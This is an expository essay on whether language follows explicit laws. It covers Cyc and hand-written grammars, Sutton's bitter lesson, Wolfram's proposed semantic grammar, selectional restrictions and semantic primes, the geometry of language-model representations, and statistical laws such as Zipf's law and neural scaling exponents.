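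In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 2017 his team had spent about 2,000 person-years and had some 24 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times his minimum. The total later reached about 30 million, at a cost of some $200 million.

Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments, but that never happened. In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, Liu concludes that it failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. In passages that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu adds that Cyc's known commercial uses rely on the standard methods of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules in one narrow field. The company behind Cyc was secretive, so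 outsiders have little data comparable to the ERG's coverage figures, and Liu's verdict may be somewhat too harsh.

Wolfram (2023) is kinder to Cyc in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. He places it in a direct line from Aristotle and Leibniz and calls it "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. The comparison with Leibniz seems right to me in one respect, unfortunately, which is that Lenat also had a calculus that worked and a table of concepts that nobody could finish.

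### Why statistical methods overtook them

Ambiguity was a large part of the problem with hand-written rules. In "I saw the man with the telescope," either the speaker or the man could have the telescope. Some common sense would help, since people use telescopes to see things, but men also carry them, so a system has to judge which reading is more likely. A statistical system can estimate that from how often similar words occur together in text, while a grammar or a logic alone cannot.

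Exceptions were another difficulty. English speakers say "systems analyst" and "weapons production" but not "flowers garden". According to Flickinger, the older ERG had no general rule for compounds that begin with a plural and relied on a list of common cases such as "systems". The 2018 version has a general rule, which contributed to the analyses of 1,055 sentences in a collection of 58,000 but also allows "flowers garden". A statistical model can give "flowers garden" a very low probability without anyone having to decide whether to allow it.

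Computers routinely parse programming languages by rule, because the designers of those languages fixed the rules before anyone wrote a program. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson suspects that human languages may be too different for the same approach to suit them. Flickinger and Bond (2003) conclude more mildly, from their work on the ERG, that a broad grammar will always need both very general and very idiosyncratic rules.

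The idiosyncratic rules make further progress laborious, because each one takes a linguist's time and can interfere with existing rules or create new ambiguity. A Sherlock Holmes story led the team to add a rule for sentences like "He arrived a hero and departed a villain", according to the release notes in DELPH-IN's *English Resource Grammar*. Another new rule, for phrases like "the parent (subsuming) class", helped with 24 of the 58,000 sentences. In 2024 the grammar still had no rule for "The harder the task, the more she relished it" or for "Nobody move". Reference books have gaps too. Flickinger points out that the 1,800-page *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* leaves out the construction in "The best thing to do is buy a new bicycle", which turns up about once in 3,000 sentences.

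A 2019 parsing competition allowed a fairly direct comparison between the hand-written ERG and trained parsers. Entrants had to turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, showing for example who does what to whom. Oepen and Flickinger ran the ERG alongside the official entries, which had learned from example graphs and contained almost no hand-written linguistics. The ERG scored 96.1% on one kind of graph, against 95.5% for the best trained parser, and 95.2% against 94.5% on another. Some trained parsers, though, were better at the links between words.

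The competition's correct answers followed the ERG's conventions, which gave the grammar an advantage. The training examples followed them too, so the trained parsers were learning from decades of grammarians' work. Still, training had recovered nearly all of the grammar's performance on this task. Oepen and Flickinger, who had spent decades writing down explicit linguistic knowledge, wrote that they were impressed and hoped to measure the contributions "(if any)" of such knowledge.

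Grammar writers have since begun to use neural networks. Parsing with the ERG is slow because the parser has so many combinations to try. In the 2019 tests, a typical newspaper sentence took about four seconds. *Grammar Assistance Using Syntactic Structures (GAUSS)* (2024) reports that parsing became three times as fast when a filter first discarded unlikely word types, and describes ongoing work on neural networks to do this filtering.

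### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), generalized from this kind of history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers who build their own understanding into a system get quick results, but they can add only so much, so progress levels off. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it, search and learning, eventually win. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

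Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and instead build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

Sutton's argument holds up well as history, and Cyc is nearly a pure case of it. It is weaker as an argument against explicit laws, because it concerns how people should look for a solution, not what form the solution will take. A computer can search for readable rules just as it can search for weights. The best reply to Sutton is that people's failure to write the laws by hand does not show that no such laws exist. The ERG and Cyc were both limited by how fast experts could write, a limit that machines do not share. *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (Sowa, 2026) describes work since 2000 on automatically deriving the kind of knowledge that Lenat's team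 coded by hand. AI agents can now also write rule systems themselves.

This reply establishes only that the laws might exist. The two projects are still the best guide to what a machine would find, and they suggest different answers. In the ERG's collection of 114,000 sentences, the rule that joins a word to the phrases it requires applies about five times per sentence, while 30 of the 300 phrase rules occur fewer than ten times each. A few hundred rules thus cover most of English syntax, and a machine that searched for a grammar might well find one short enough to study. Cyc had 30 million assertions and still wasn't complete. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take almost a year. If common sense really does consist of assertions like these, a machine could perhaps collect them all, but no person could keep them all in mind.

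## What would a grammar of meaning look like?

Wolfram is betting that the rules of meaning will be more like those of syntax than like Cyc's ever-growing list of assertions. A syntactic grammar treats "elephant" as just a noun and "travel" as just a verb, but a semantic grammar needs finer categories. Wolfram suggests the concepts of moving and of an object that stays the same object wherever it is, along with a rule that such objects can move. Even this rule assumes something about how the world works, so he thinks a semantic grammar has to be based on a model of the world.

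### The symbolic discourse language

Wolfram wants to write this model in a "computational language", in which things in the world have exact symbols that a program can compute with. He has been building one, the Wolfram Language, for more than four decades. Its symbol for New York City stands for the legal entity and the area within its borders, and a user who types "nyc" gets the same symbol. Wolfram explains in *What Kind of a Thing Is the Wolfram Language?* that planets are symbols too, so a program can divide one planet's mass by another's. In conversation, people can leave open whether "planet" includes planets of other stars, but the designer of a computational language has to decide.

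The Wolfram Language does not cover most everyday talk. It can represent "two pounds of apples" in the sentence "I bought two pounds of apples" and work out the apples' nutritional content, but in 2023 it had no way to represent "I bought". Wolfram calls the missing part a symbolic discourse language.

Wolfram's fullest sketch of such a grammar dates from 2016. *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* takes the sentence "You should eat a banana" as an example. The language's designer picks one standard meaning for "eat", such as a person or animal ingesting food, and ignores others, such as the one in "this function eats its arguments". The verb then works like a function with one slot for the eater and another for the food. "You" becomes a variable that stands for some particular person. The language also needs what Wolfram calls calculi, sets of rules for reasoning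 about time, space and so on. One such rule is that if something moves from A to B and then from B to C, it has moved from A to C.

He doesn't expect a general theory to guide any of this. He advises building each piece when someone needs it and unifying similar pieces later. He also thinks computational irreducibility means no such framework can ever be complete.

In 2016 he mainly wanted the language for writing contracts, and for that purpose it helps to ignore tone and phrasing. His question-answering site already does this. It turns "2+2" and "hey, will you work out 2+2 for me" into the same symbols and answers 4 to both. According to the textbook chapter *Semantics and Semantic Interpretation*, one reason to represent meaning is that it lets a program ignore differences in how people describe the same situation.

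But a language model has to predict exactly those differences. After "hey, will you", it needs a probability for "work", and a symbol for 2+2 contains no information about that. Even a finished discourse language would need another system to turn its symbols into ordinary English, and Wolfram plans to use a language model for this. In his 2024 essay *Five Most Productive Years*, he expects the model to handle the conversation and the "poetry" while the discourse language keeps the reasoning correct. This design is sensible, but it still needs a neural network.

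### Has Wolfram made progress?

In 2016 Wolfram wrote that he had been thinking about a discourse language for nearly 40 years and finally had the framework to build it. In the 2024 essay, he admits he didn't get around to designing the specifics then. The success of language models changed his mind, and he announced that he and his colleagues had launched "a serious project". His example was now "I'm going to drink a glass of orange juice". The Wolfram Language could represent the glass of orange juice but not the drinking. He listed calculi that people still had to write, including ones for motion, life (such as eating and dying) and human desires. Cyc's team spent decades trying to write down much of this.

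He doesn't seem to have published a design since. In a December 2025 question-and-answer session, Wolfram listed many goals for 2026, covering physics, biology, economics and possibly a symbolic language for robotics. He did not mention the discourse language, though he said he was surely forgetting some projects. None of the ten essays he posted between November 2025 and August 2026 has the discourse language in its title. Wolfram (2026) announced in *Launching Version 15 of Wolfram Language & Mathematica* that the Wolfram Language did gain symbolic forms for music, from single notes to whole scores.

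This is weak evidence that the project has failed, especially since Wolfram once finished another project about 50 years after starting it. But it means nobody outside his company can test his semantic grammar yet, so the best option is to build a small one.

### A toy semantic grammar

The dictionary sorts words into kinds. People are animals, and animals are physical things. Elephants and walruses are animals, electrons are physical things, fish are both animals and food, and the Moon is both a physical thing and a place. Theories are ideas. There are six rules:

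1. An animal can eat food.
2. A physical thing can travel to a place.
3. A physical thing can have a colour.
4. An animal can be inquisitive.
5. An animal can do something for a physical thing, meaning in order to get it.
6. A person can say something.

A sentence passes if the rules allow every combination in it.

"Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" breaks four of the six rules. Electrons are not animals, so they can't be inquisitive, eat, or do anything to get fish. Theories are not food or physical things, so nothing can eat them and they can't be blue. "The elephant traveled to the Moon" passes under rule 2, as Wolfram says it should, because a semantic grammar is supposed to allow sentences about things that have never happened.

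The toy grammar works quite well so far. It allows "blue electrons" even though electrons are too small to have a colour, but adding another category would fix that.

Metaphor is harder. "Inflation ate our savings" is clear, but it breaks rule 1 twice, because inflation is not an animal and savings are not food. We could add a rule that a process can eat a quantity, where "eat" means "use up", but that rule would also allow "Sleep ate the temperature". Wolfram leaves metaphors out, which is reasonable for contracts, but a replacement for a language model has to handle them because people use them constantly. Wolfram uses one when he writes that a discourse language has the poetry "crushed" out of it, and a rule that people can crush only physical things would reject that sentence.

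Fiction causes a different problem. In Lewis Carroll's poem "The Walrus and the Carpenter", the Walrus says that the time has come to talk of many things. This breaks rule 6, because a walrus is not a person. Wolfram would set up a separate environment for each fictional world, such as one in which the dinosaurs never died out. In the environment for Carroll's poem, walruses would count as people, so the sentence would satisfy rule 6.

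But the poem doesn't come with a list of its differences from the real world. Carroll's oysters wear clean shoes, and the narrator remarks that this is odd because they have no feet. To get the joke, a reader has to accept walking, talking oysters but still expect shoes to go on feet. Readers do this easily. A semantic grammar would need a way to build a new world model from a few lines of verse, and nothing in the six rules shows how to do that.

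The toy also rejects "Electrons don't eat theories", which is true.

### Selectional restrictions

Linguists debated most of this in the 1960s. In *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed a dictionary that labels each meaning of a word with markers such as "human" or "physical object". Selectional restrictions specify which markers a word requires in the words it combines with. Katz and Fodor used these restrictions both to reject nonsense and to choose between meanings. For example, "ball" can mean a round object or a dance, but in "The man hits the colorful ball", "hits" requires a physical object, which rules out the dance.

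Katz and Fodor also knew of cases that their markers could not settle. Alligator shoes are made from alligators, while horse shoes are made for horses. Alligators and horses are both animals, so speakers interpret the phrases by knowing what people do with each animal. Katz and Fodor thought that a theory covering every such case would have to contain everything speakers know about the world, and they did not try to build one.

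Other linguists doubted that the restrictions were part of language. James McCawley argued that someone who seriously says their toothbrush is alive and trying to kill them needs a psychiatrist rather than an English lesson. We know something is wrong because we understand the sentence. If McCawley is right, a semantic grammar would mostly be a list of things that are absurd to believe, and a complete one would be about as long as Cyc.

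In the 1970s Yorick Wilks proposed treating the restrictions as preferences. In his example "My car drinks gasoline", "drinks" prefers an animal as its subject, but his program accepts the car if it finds no better reading. In the 1990s Philip Resnik worked out how to measure such preferences from text. He defined the strength of a verb's preference as

$$S(v)=\sum_c P(c\mid v)\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid v)}{P(c)},$$

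where $P(c)$ is the share of all verbs' objects that belong to class $c$, and $P(c\mid v)$ is the share for the verb $v$. Suppose that food makes up 10% of objects in general but 90% of the objects of "eat", and that everything else forms a single class. The strength is then 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂ (1/9), or about 2.5 bits. A verb like "see", which takes almost any object, would score close to zero. This handles metaphors much better than a strict rule does, since an unusual object just gets a low probability. But the probabilities now come from counting text, which is also how an n-gram table gets them.

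Language models seem to learn something like these restrictions. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2023), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 on pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in giving "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than "The boy tutored the nanny".

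This supports Wolfram to some extent. A short rule, that buyers are people, is enough to exclude the laptop as a buyer, and the models behave as if they follow it. No such rule separates the two sentences about the nanny and the boy, because both are possible and one is just more likely. Newer models probably do better on such pairs, but a semantic grammar still wouldn't show which sentence is more likely.

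### Primitive acts and semantic primes

Wolfram overlooks quite a lot of work when he writes that people have done little since Aristotle to work out which basic concepts a discourse language needs. That work includes a symbolic form for "I bought" that is about 50 years old.

In the 1970s, the AI researcher Roger Schank tried to reduce all verbs to about a dozen primitive acts. PTRANS, for example, is a change of location, INGEST is taking something into the body, and ATRANS is the transfer of a relation such as possession. "I bought apples" becomes two linked ATRANS acts: the apples go from the seller to me, and money goes from me to the seller. "The grocer sold me apples" becomes the same pair, so a program can work out who has the apples whichever verb the speaker used.

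The notation loses detail, since walking and limping to the shop are both basically PTRANS. It also isn't enough to follow even a simple story. If a man orders lobster in a restaurant, pays and leaves, readers assume that he ate the lobster. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson added "scripts" to supply such assumptions. The restaurant script lists the usual events in order: sitting down, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. But somebody had to write each script by hand, and covering other situations would take a great many more.

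The linguist Anna Wierzbicka looked for basic meanings in another way, by asking which ones every human language can express. She took the idea from Leibniz's search for simple concepts. She proposed 14 such "semantic primes" in 1972, and the list has since grown to 65, including "I", "someone", "want", "know", "good" and "not". Other words get definitions written in primes. A simplified definition of "X lied to Y" would be:

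- X said something to Y
- X knew that it was not true
- X wanted Y to think that it was true

This is explicit and easy to read, and it might even help someone learning the word. Physical objects are harder to define this way. Wierzbicka's definition of "cup" takes hundreds of words, because it has to explain the shape, the size, the handle and what people do with it. So a theory of meaning with a short list of primes can still be long, because most of its length is in the definitions.

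Language models can now help to write these definitions. *Towards Universal Semantics With Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, to define words in primes. Their definitions were more accurate and easier to translate than those of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. This could remove much of the labour that limited earlier projects. The result would be a dictionary that people could read, but a program couldn't work out from the definition of "lie" when someone is likely to lie or what they will say.

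### Semantic laws of motion

Wolfram's other idea is more like physics. A language model represents a piece of text as a vector, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to be close together, and sentences about cranes that are birds lie apart from sentences about cranes that are machines. As the model adds words, the point moves, and Wolfram asks whether "semantic laws of motion" limit where it can go if the text is to stay meaningful. The mathematician Le Bruyn summed up Wolfram's proposals by suggesting that language models may work by combining logic and geometry.

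Wolfram plotted some of these paths, flattened to two dimensions, with the model always adding its most probable word. He saw no obvious law. He then plotted the other probable words at each step, which formed a fan pointing in a more or less definite direction. He said a three-dimensional plot of 40 steps looked "like a mess".

He suspects that he may have used the wrong coordinates. In the right ones, the paths might be geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines on a curved surface, such as the shortest flight path between two cities. His suspicion is reasonable, since planets also seem to wander back and forth when seen from Earth, but their paths look much simpler with the Sun at the centre. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two or three can also make a simple path look tangled.

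In a trivial sense, a law of motion already exists. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes it as

$$H_{t+1}=F(H_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the set of vectors for the text at step $t$ and $F$ is a pass through the network. If the program always picks the most probable token, this equation determines the whole path. But $F$ contains every weight in the network, so it is no simpler than the network itself. Wolfram needs a much shorter formula that gives nearly the same path.

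#### Paths through the layers

The best-known attempt to find one studies a different path from Wolfram's, the movement of the vectors from layer to layer as the network predicts a single token. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this movement for many texts. The paths cluster along a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and a Langevin equation with only a few parameters describes them well. Physicists use such equations to describe motion under a steady force plus random kicks, such as that of a pollen grain struck by water molecules.

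Sarfati and colleagues call it remarkable that something so complex reduces to such a simple form, and their equation is probably the closest thing yet to a semantic law of motion. The equation includes a random term, but the network's layers always produce the same vectors from the same text. The random term stands for everything the equation leaves out, which may well include much of what distinguishes one text from another. The equation describes many paths collectively, but a program choosing between "all" and "the" after "So long and thanks for" has to get one particular path right.

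Some researchers have used the same kind of path to study how models work. *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, a follow-up, reports that models go through distinct stages of learning. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) looks at ambiguity in three small models, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. In all three, the paths for different readings of an ambiguous text start to separate about 20–25% of the way through the network, then move apart gradually over several layers. In a 24-layer network, the separation would start around the fifth or sixth layer.

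The study suggests that if different models share the same geometry, that geometry may come from language itself rather than the network's design. This would help Wolfram's case, because the geometry would then be a clue to a law of language. But all three models are transformers that learned to predict the next token, so their shared design could also explain the similarity. Comparing them with a very different type of network would be a more convincing test.

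#### Paths through written reasoning

Other work is closer to what Wolfram plotted, because it follows a model as it writes. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, record the position $h$ after each sentence of a model's reasoning and describe its movement by

$$dh=\mu(h,Z)\,dt+B(h,Z)\,dW.$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift (the average direction of movement), $dW$ is random noise, and $B$ sets the size of the noise. $Z$ is the reasoning's current "regime", and both the drift and the noise can change when the regime changes.

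The full space of most models has more than 2,048 dimensions, which makes the equation impractical to fit, so Carson and Reisizadeh reduced the space to 40. Those 40 dimensions hold only about half of the variation in some 9,800 paths, and the equation's noise term absorbs part of that half. The result may be good enough to detect when a model's reasoning is going off course, which is one of their aims, but it isn't enough to write the next sentence.

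*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) tests whether a trained operator can predict the final vector of a model's reasoning without going through the steps in between. It uses two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which write out their reasoning on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The experiment is close to a direct test of computational irreducibility, since an irreducible process has no shortcut to its result. If the operator works in some field, reasoning in that field is more regular than it looks. But the operator is also trained, so someone would still have to work out what rule it follows.

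## Which quantitative laws of language are known, and what do they predict?

Several laws of language have formulas and measured values, though nobody has found a semantic law of motion. Recent work uses the known laws to predict how quickly a neural network improves as it trains on more text.

### Zipf, Heaps and Hilberg

According to Zipf's law, the word with frequency rank $r$ makes up a share of a text that is roughly

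$$f(r)=\frac{C}{r}.$$

For English, *The Zipf law for random texts with unequal probabilities of occurrence* (2012) gives $C$ as about 0.1. In a million words, the most common word should therefore occur about 100,000 times, the tenth about 10,000 times and the thousandth about 100 times. These counts can only be approximate, because the predicted shares of 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on add up to 1 at about rank 12,400, which would leave no share for rarer words. Dividing $C$ by $r^z$ instead of $r$, with $z$ slightly above 1, avoids this.

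Heaps' law is about vocabulary. The number of different words in a text of $t$ words is roughly

$$V(t)=A\,t^{v},\qquad 0<v<1.$$

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives the exponent $v$ as about 0.8 for novel-length texts. Doubling the length then multiplies the vocabulary by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74. New words keep appearing, but less and less often.

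Hilberg's hypothesis is about how predictable text is. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. The more letters they had already seen, the less uncertain they were, until the uncertainty seemed to level off at about 100 letters. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, recount how Hilberg reinterpreted these data in 1990. He argued that the uncertainty keeps falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so that four times as much context halves it. The modern version of his hypothesis allows for a floor $h$ that the uncertainty per token never goes below:

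$$H(t)-h\,t\approx B\,t^{b},\qquad 0<b<1,$$

where $H(t)$ is the total uncertainty, or entropy, of $t$ tokens.

So the longer a passage is, the more information it contains about the next passage of the same length. If $b$ is 0.5, 10,000 words contain ten times as much information about the next 10,000 as 100 words do about the next 100. In an n-gram model this growth would soon stop, because the model predicts each word from only the previous few.

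Researchers can now play Shannon's guessing game with language models, which makes much longer contexts practical. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) did this with four fairly small models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On ordinary web text, the next character was still getting easier to predict with about 10,000 characters of context, though much more slowly than data from shorter contexts would suggest. For poems, the improvement seemed to level off.

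Lufkin and colleagues measured how much a model gains each time its context doubles. Their theory predicts that if text has the same kind of structure at every scale, this gain shrinks as a power of the context length, and curves for different lengths coincide once rescaled. They found this in long documents using four models with up to 70 billion weights. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) proposes a related law, that the influence of earlier text is roughly proportional to 1/distance. The exponent on distance averaged 1.04 across ten collections of text. With an exponent of exactly 1, text 10 to 100 places back has as much total influence as text 100 to 1,000 places back.

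The value of $b$ is much less certain than the shape of the curve. Hilberg estimated it at 0.5, while methods based on text compression have given 0.8 or even 0.95. *L²M* (2025) used language models to estimate the information that adjacent passages share. According to a summary by Lufkin and colleagues, its exponents ranged from about 0.57 to 0.76.

### From Zipf's law to neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its training data, its number of weights or its computing power grows. For data, the usual form is

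$$L(D)=E+\frac{B}{D^{a}},$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy on new text, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is a floor that no amount of data can lower. A well-known early estimate of $a$, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, was 0.095. At that rate, halving the error above the floor takes about 1,500 times as much data. AI companies use such curves to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

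Dębowski's paper derives neural scaling laws from Zipf's law in three steps. Zipf's law implies Heaps' law, which implies Hilberg's hypothesis, which implies neural scaling. He illustrates the argument with a toy language called the Santa Fe process, which draws on an endless list of random yes-or-no facts. To write each token, a program picks a number, with low numbers more likely according to Zipf's law, and gives the number and the fact at that position in the list. A text might begin "fact 2: yes; fact 7: no; fact 2: yes". The text never contradicts itself, but it keeps introducing new facts, which a reader can't predict.

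Each of the three steps needs its own assumptions.

1. **Zipf to Heaps.** Dębowski assumes that a text's statistics stay the same throughout, and that using a word once does not raise the chance of using it again too much. Words in real texts come in bursts, since a story that mentions a lighthouse once will probably mention it again soon. His proof allows for some of this, but the resulting bound is weaker.
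2. **Heaps to Hilberg.** He assumes that each token refers to some unit of knowledge, as in the toy language, and that every new unit contains a minimum amount of information that a reader could not have worked out from earlier ones.
3. **Hilberg to neural scaling.** He assumes that a model can hold only a limited amount of information, and he judges it on the test text that suits it worst. He also treats limits on computing power as limits on information, which he admits is harder to justify.

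The second step seems the weakest to me, because facts about the real world often help predict one another. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can guess that it has a heart, so the later statement that it has one adds almost no information. Dębowski calls the toy language highly idealized and regards a more general version of this step as an open problem.

The result is a limit rather than an exact prediction. For training data it is

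$$a\le 1-b.$$

If $b$ is 0.8, then $a$ can be at most 0.2, and doubling the data can remove at most 13% of the error above the floor. Kaplan's 0.095 is well within this limit. But *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites estimates of 0.28 and 0.37 for Chinchilla, a later family of models, and both exceed the limit. The lower values of $b$ from *L²M* would raise the limit to between 0.24 and 0.43, so the data don't yet test it very precisely.

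Exact predictions are possible for simpler models. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) studies a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. The paper derives the model's error from its capacity and the token frequencies, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text.

### Predicting the exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the value of $a$ from two measurements of a text collection.

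The first measurement is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. Seeing "peanut" makes "butter" much more likely as the next word but has little effect on which word comes 50 places later. For every pair of tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$, the team compares how often $\nu$ appears $n$ places after $\mu$ with how often this would happen by chance:

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n)=P(\mu,\ \nu\text{ after }n\text{ places})-P(\mu)P(\nu).$$

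This gives a large table for each distance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the table falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

The second measurement is how quickly the next token gets easier to predict as context grows. With $n$ tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its floor by an amount that falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.

The derivation then has four steps:

1. With $D$ training tokens, the estimates in the correlation table have random errors of about $1/\sqrt{D}$.
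2. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than these errors, so the model can use context only up to a distance $n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. The model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its error is therefore about as low as $n^*$ tokens of context allow, and falls as $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$.
4. Combining these gives an error above the floor proportional to $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, so

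$$a=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

The formula has no adjustable constants. The team tested it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted scaling exponent a | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Predicted cut in error from ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

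The team then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each collection. The error fell at about the predicted rate, within statistical uncertainty for WikiText and for most of the range on TinyStories. The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length $n$. These curves look quite different, but they should coincide when the amount of data is divided by $n^{2\beta}$ and the error by $n^{-\gamma}$. They roughly do, which is better evidence than a single matching exponent because the same two exponents have to fit many curves.

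The evidence has some weaknesses. Long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so the team couldn't measure $\gamma$ by counting and used trained networks instead. This looks a little circular, though different kinds of model gave similar results, including one that just looks up matching passages in the training text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so only the WikiText results test the theory on human writing. The correlations in WikiText fell in two stages, and the team used only the first, up to about 32 tokens. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use more than 100,000.

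Step 3 also depends on the learner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for n-gram models and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast for them to learn what each one implies. The formula therefore describes deep networks as well as language. A readable model built from a table of word sequences would probably need much more data to reach the same error.

### Do the exponents come from language?

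The shape of a learning curve might have little to do with language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on random walks over a graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links. Each walk is the sequence of points visited by following links at random. These sequences follow nothing like Zipf's law, and the next point depends only on the current one. The transformers' error still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. A scaling law is therefore not evidence that language has special statistical structure.

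They also trained transformers on simpler and simpler versions of English, ending with text generated from a table of word pairs. The data exponent stayed at about 0.5, and only the exponent for model size changed steadily. This is hard to reconcile with Cagnetta and colleagues' account, under which the data exponent should have changed because text generated from word pairs has lost most of English's long-range structure.

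Liu and Gore think that the data exponent is always about 1/3. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As a model becomes nearly certain about some tokens, softmax makes its further corrections smaller, so progress slows in the same way whatever the text is about. In their view, the data affect only the constant $B$ in the formula above. The two Chinchilla estimates are on either side of 1/3, which is consistent with this view, but it also implies that TinyStories and WikiText should have the same exponent.

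There are three candidate values for roughly the same exponent: 0.14 to 0.19, 1/3 and 0.5. Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor $E$ when fitting a curve can more than halve the fitted exponent, and the main fits by Cagnetta and colleagues leave it out. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns more generally that these exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of fitting too simple a formula. I think Cagnetta and colleagues have the most impressive test, since they predicted whole families of curves from measured properties of the text. But deciding between the theories would take a test on much larger models, with several kinds of text whose predicted exponents differ widely.

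### Universals across languages

Some laws of language describe what languages have in common. Joseph Greenberg, who pioneered this kind of research, noticed that languages which usually put the verb after the object also tend to put words like "from" after the noun. Japanese does both, so "from Tokyo" is literally "Tokyo from". Linguists call such if-then patterns universals, although most have exceptions.

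Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals on a database of the world's grammars. The test covered more than 1,700 languages, according to the Max Planck Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025). A simple statistical analysis supported 174 universals. But languages are not independent evidence, because related languages inherit shared features, as Spanish and Italian did from Latin, and neighbouring languages borrow from each other. Once the team accounted for ancestry and location, only 89 still had support.

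The team also checked whether the paired features tend to change together as languages evolve, and 60 universals passed both tests. The success rate varied a lot by type:

- Of 30 hierarchies, in which a rarer feature implies a more common one, 24 passed. One example is that languages with a special form for exactly two things also have a plural.
- Of 65 universals linking one word order to another, as Greenberg's does, 24 passed.
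- Of 72 linking word order to some other part of grammar, 8 passed.
- Of the 24 remaining ones, 4 passed.

With these laws, a linguist who knows only that a newly recorded language puts its verbs last can make a good guess about whether its word for "from" comes before or after the noun. The laws are less useful for replacing a language model, because there is already plenty of English text from which a model or a person writing a grammar can learn where "from" goes.

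The same combinations evolved repeatedly in different language families, which suggests common pressures from how people think and communicate. But Verkerk and colleagues say that comparing languages, as their study does, cannot identify those pressures.

### Why languages are built from parts

Futrell and Hahn, in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, propose one such pressure. People have limited memory, so a language should be easier to use if they don't have to remember much of what came earlier in order to predict what comes next. Futrell and Hahn measure this with

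$$E_{\text{pred}}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(h_n-h),$$

where $h_n$ is the uncertainty about a symbol given the $n-1$ symbols before it, and $h$ is the level that this uncertainty eventually reaches. The sum, called predictive information, is small when a few preceding symbols are enough for a good prediction.

A language could divide the world into words in many ways. An English speaker might describe a picture as "a cat with a dog". Another language might use "gol" for a cat's head together with a dog's head, and "nar" for the two bodies, so its speakers would describe the same picture as "a gol with a nar". A third might have a single word, "vek", for the whole scene. Futrell and Hahn's theory explains why no human language uses words like "gol", "nar" or "vek".

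The simplest example is a language for reporting how three weighted coins landed. A systematic language uses one letter for each coin, and its predictive information is 2 bits. All 2 bits are for keeping track of position, because a listener has to know which of four things comes next (the first, second or third letter, or the gap between words), and log₂ 4 is 2. A holistic language assigns the eight possible strings to the eight outcomes without matching letters to coins. Its earlier letters also help predict the later ones, which raises the predictive information to 2.17 bits. Among all unambiguous languages with three-letter words and a two-letter alphabet, only the systematic ones reach the minimum of 2 bits.

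The result changes if two of the coins tend to land the same way. If this correlation is strong enough, the best language has a two-letter "word" for each joint outcome of those two coins. Similarly, fur, whiskers and four legs usually come together, so English uses one word, "cat", for all of them. The number of cats is largely independent of these features, so English marks it with a separate ending, "-s".

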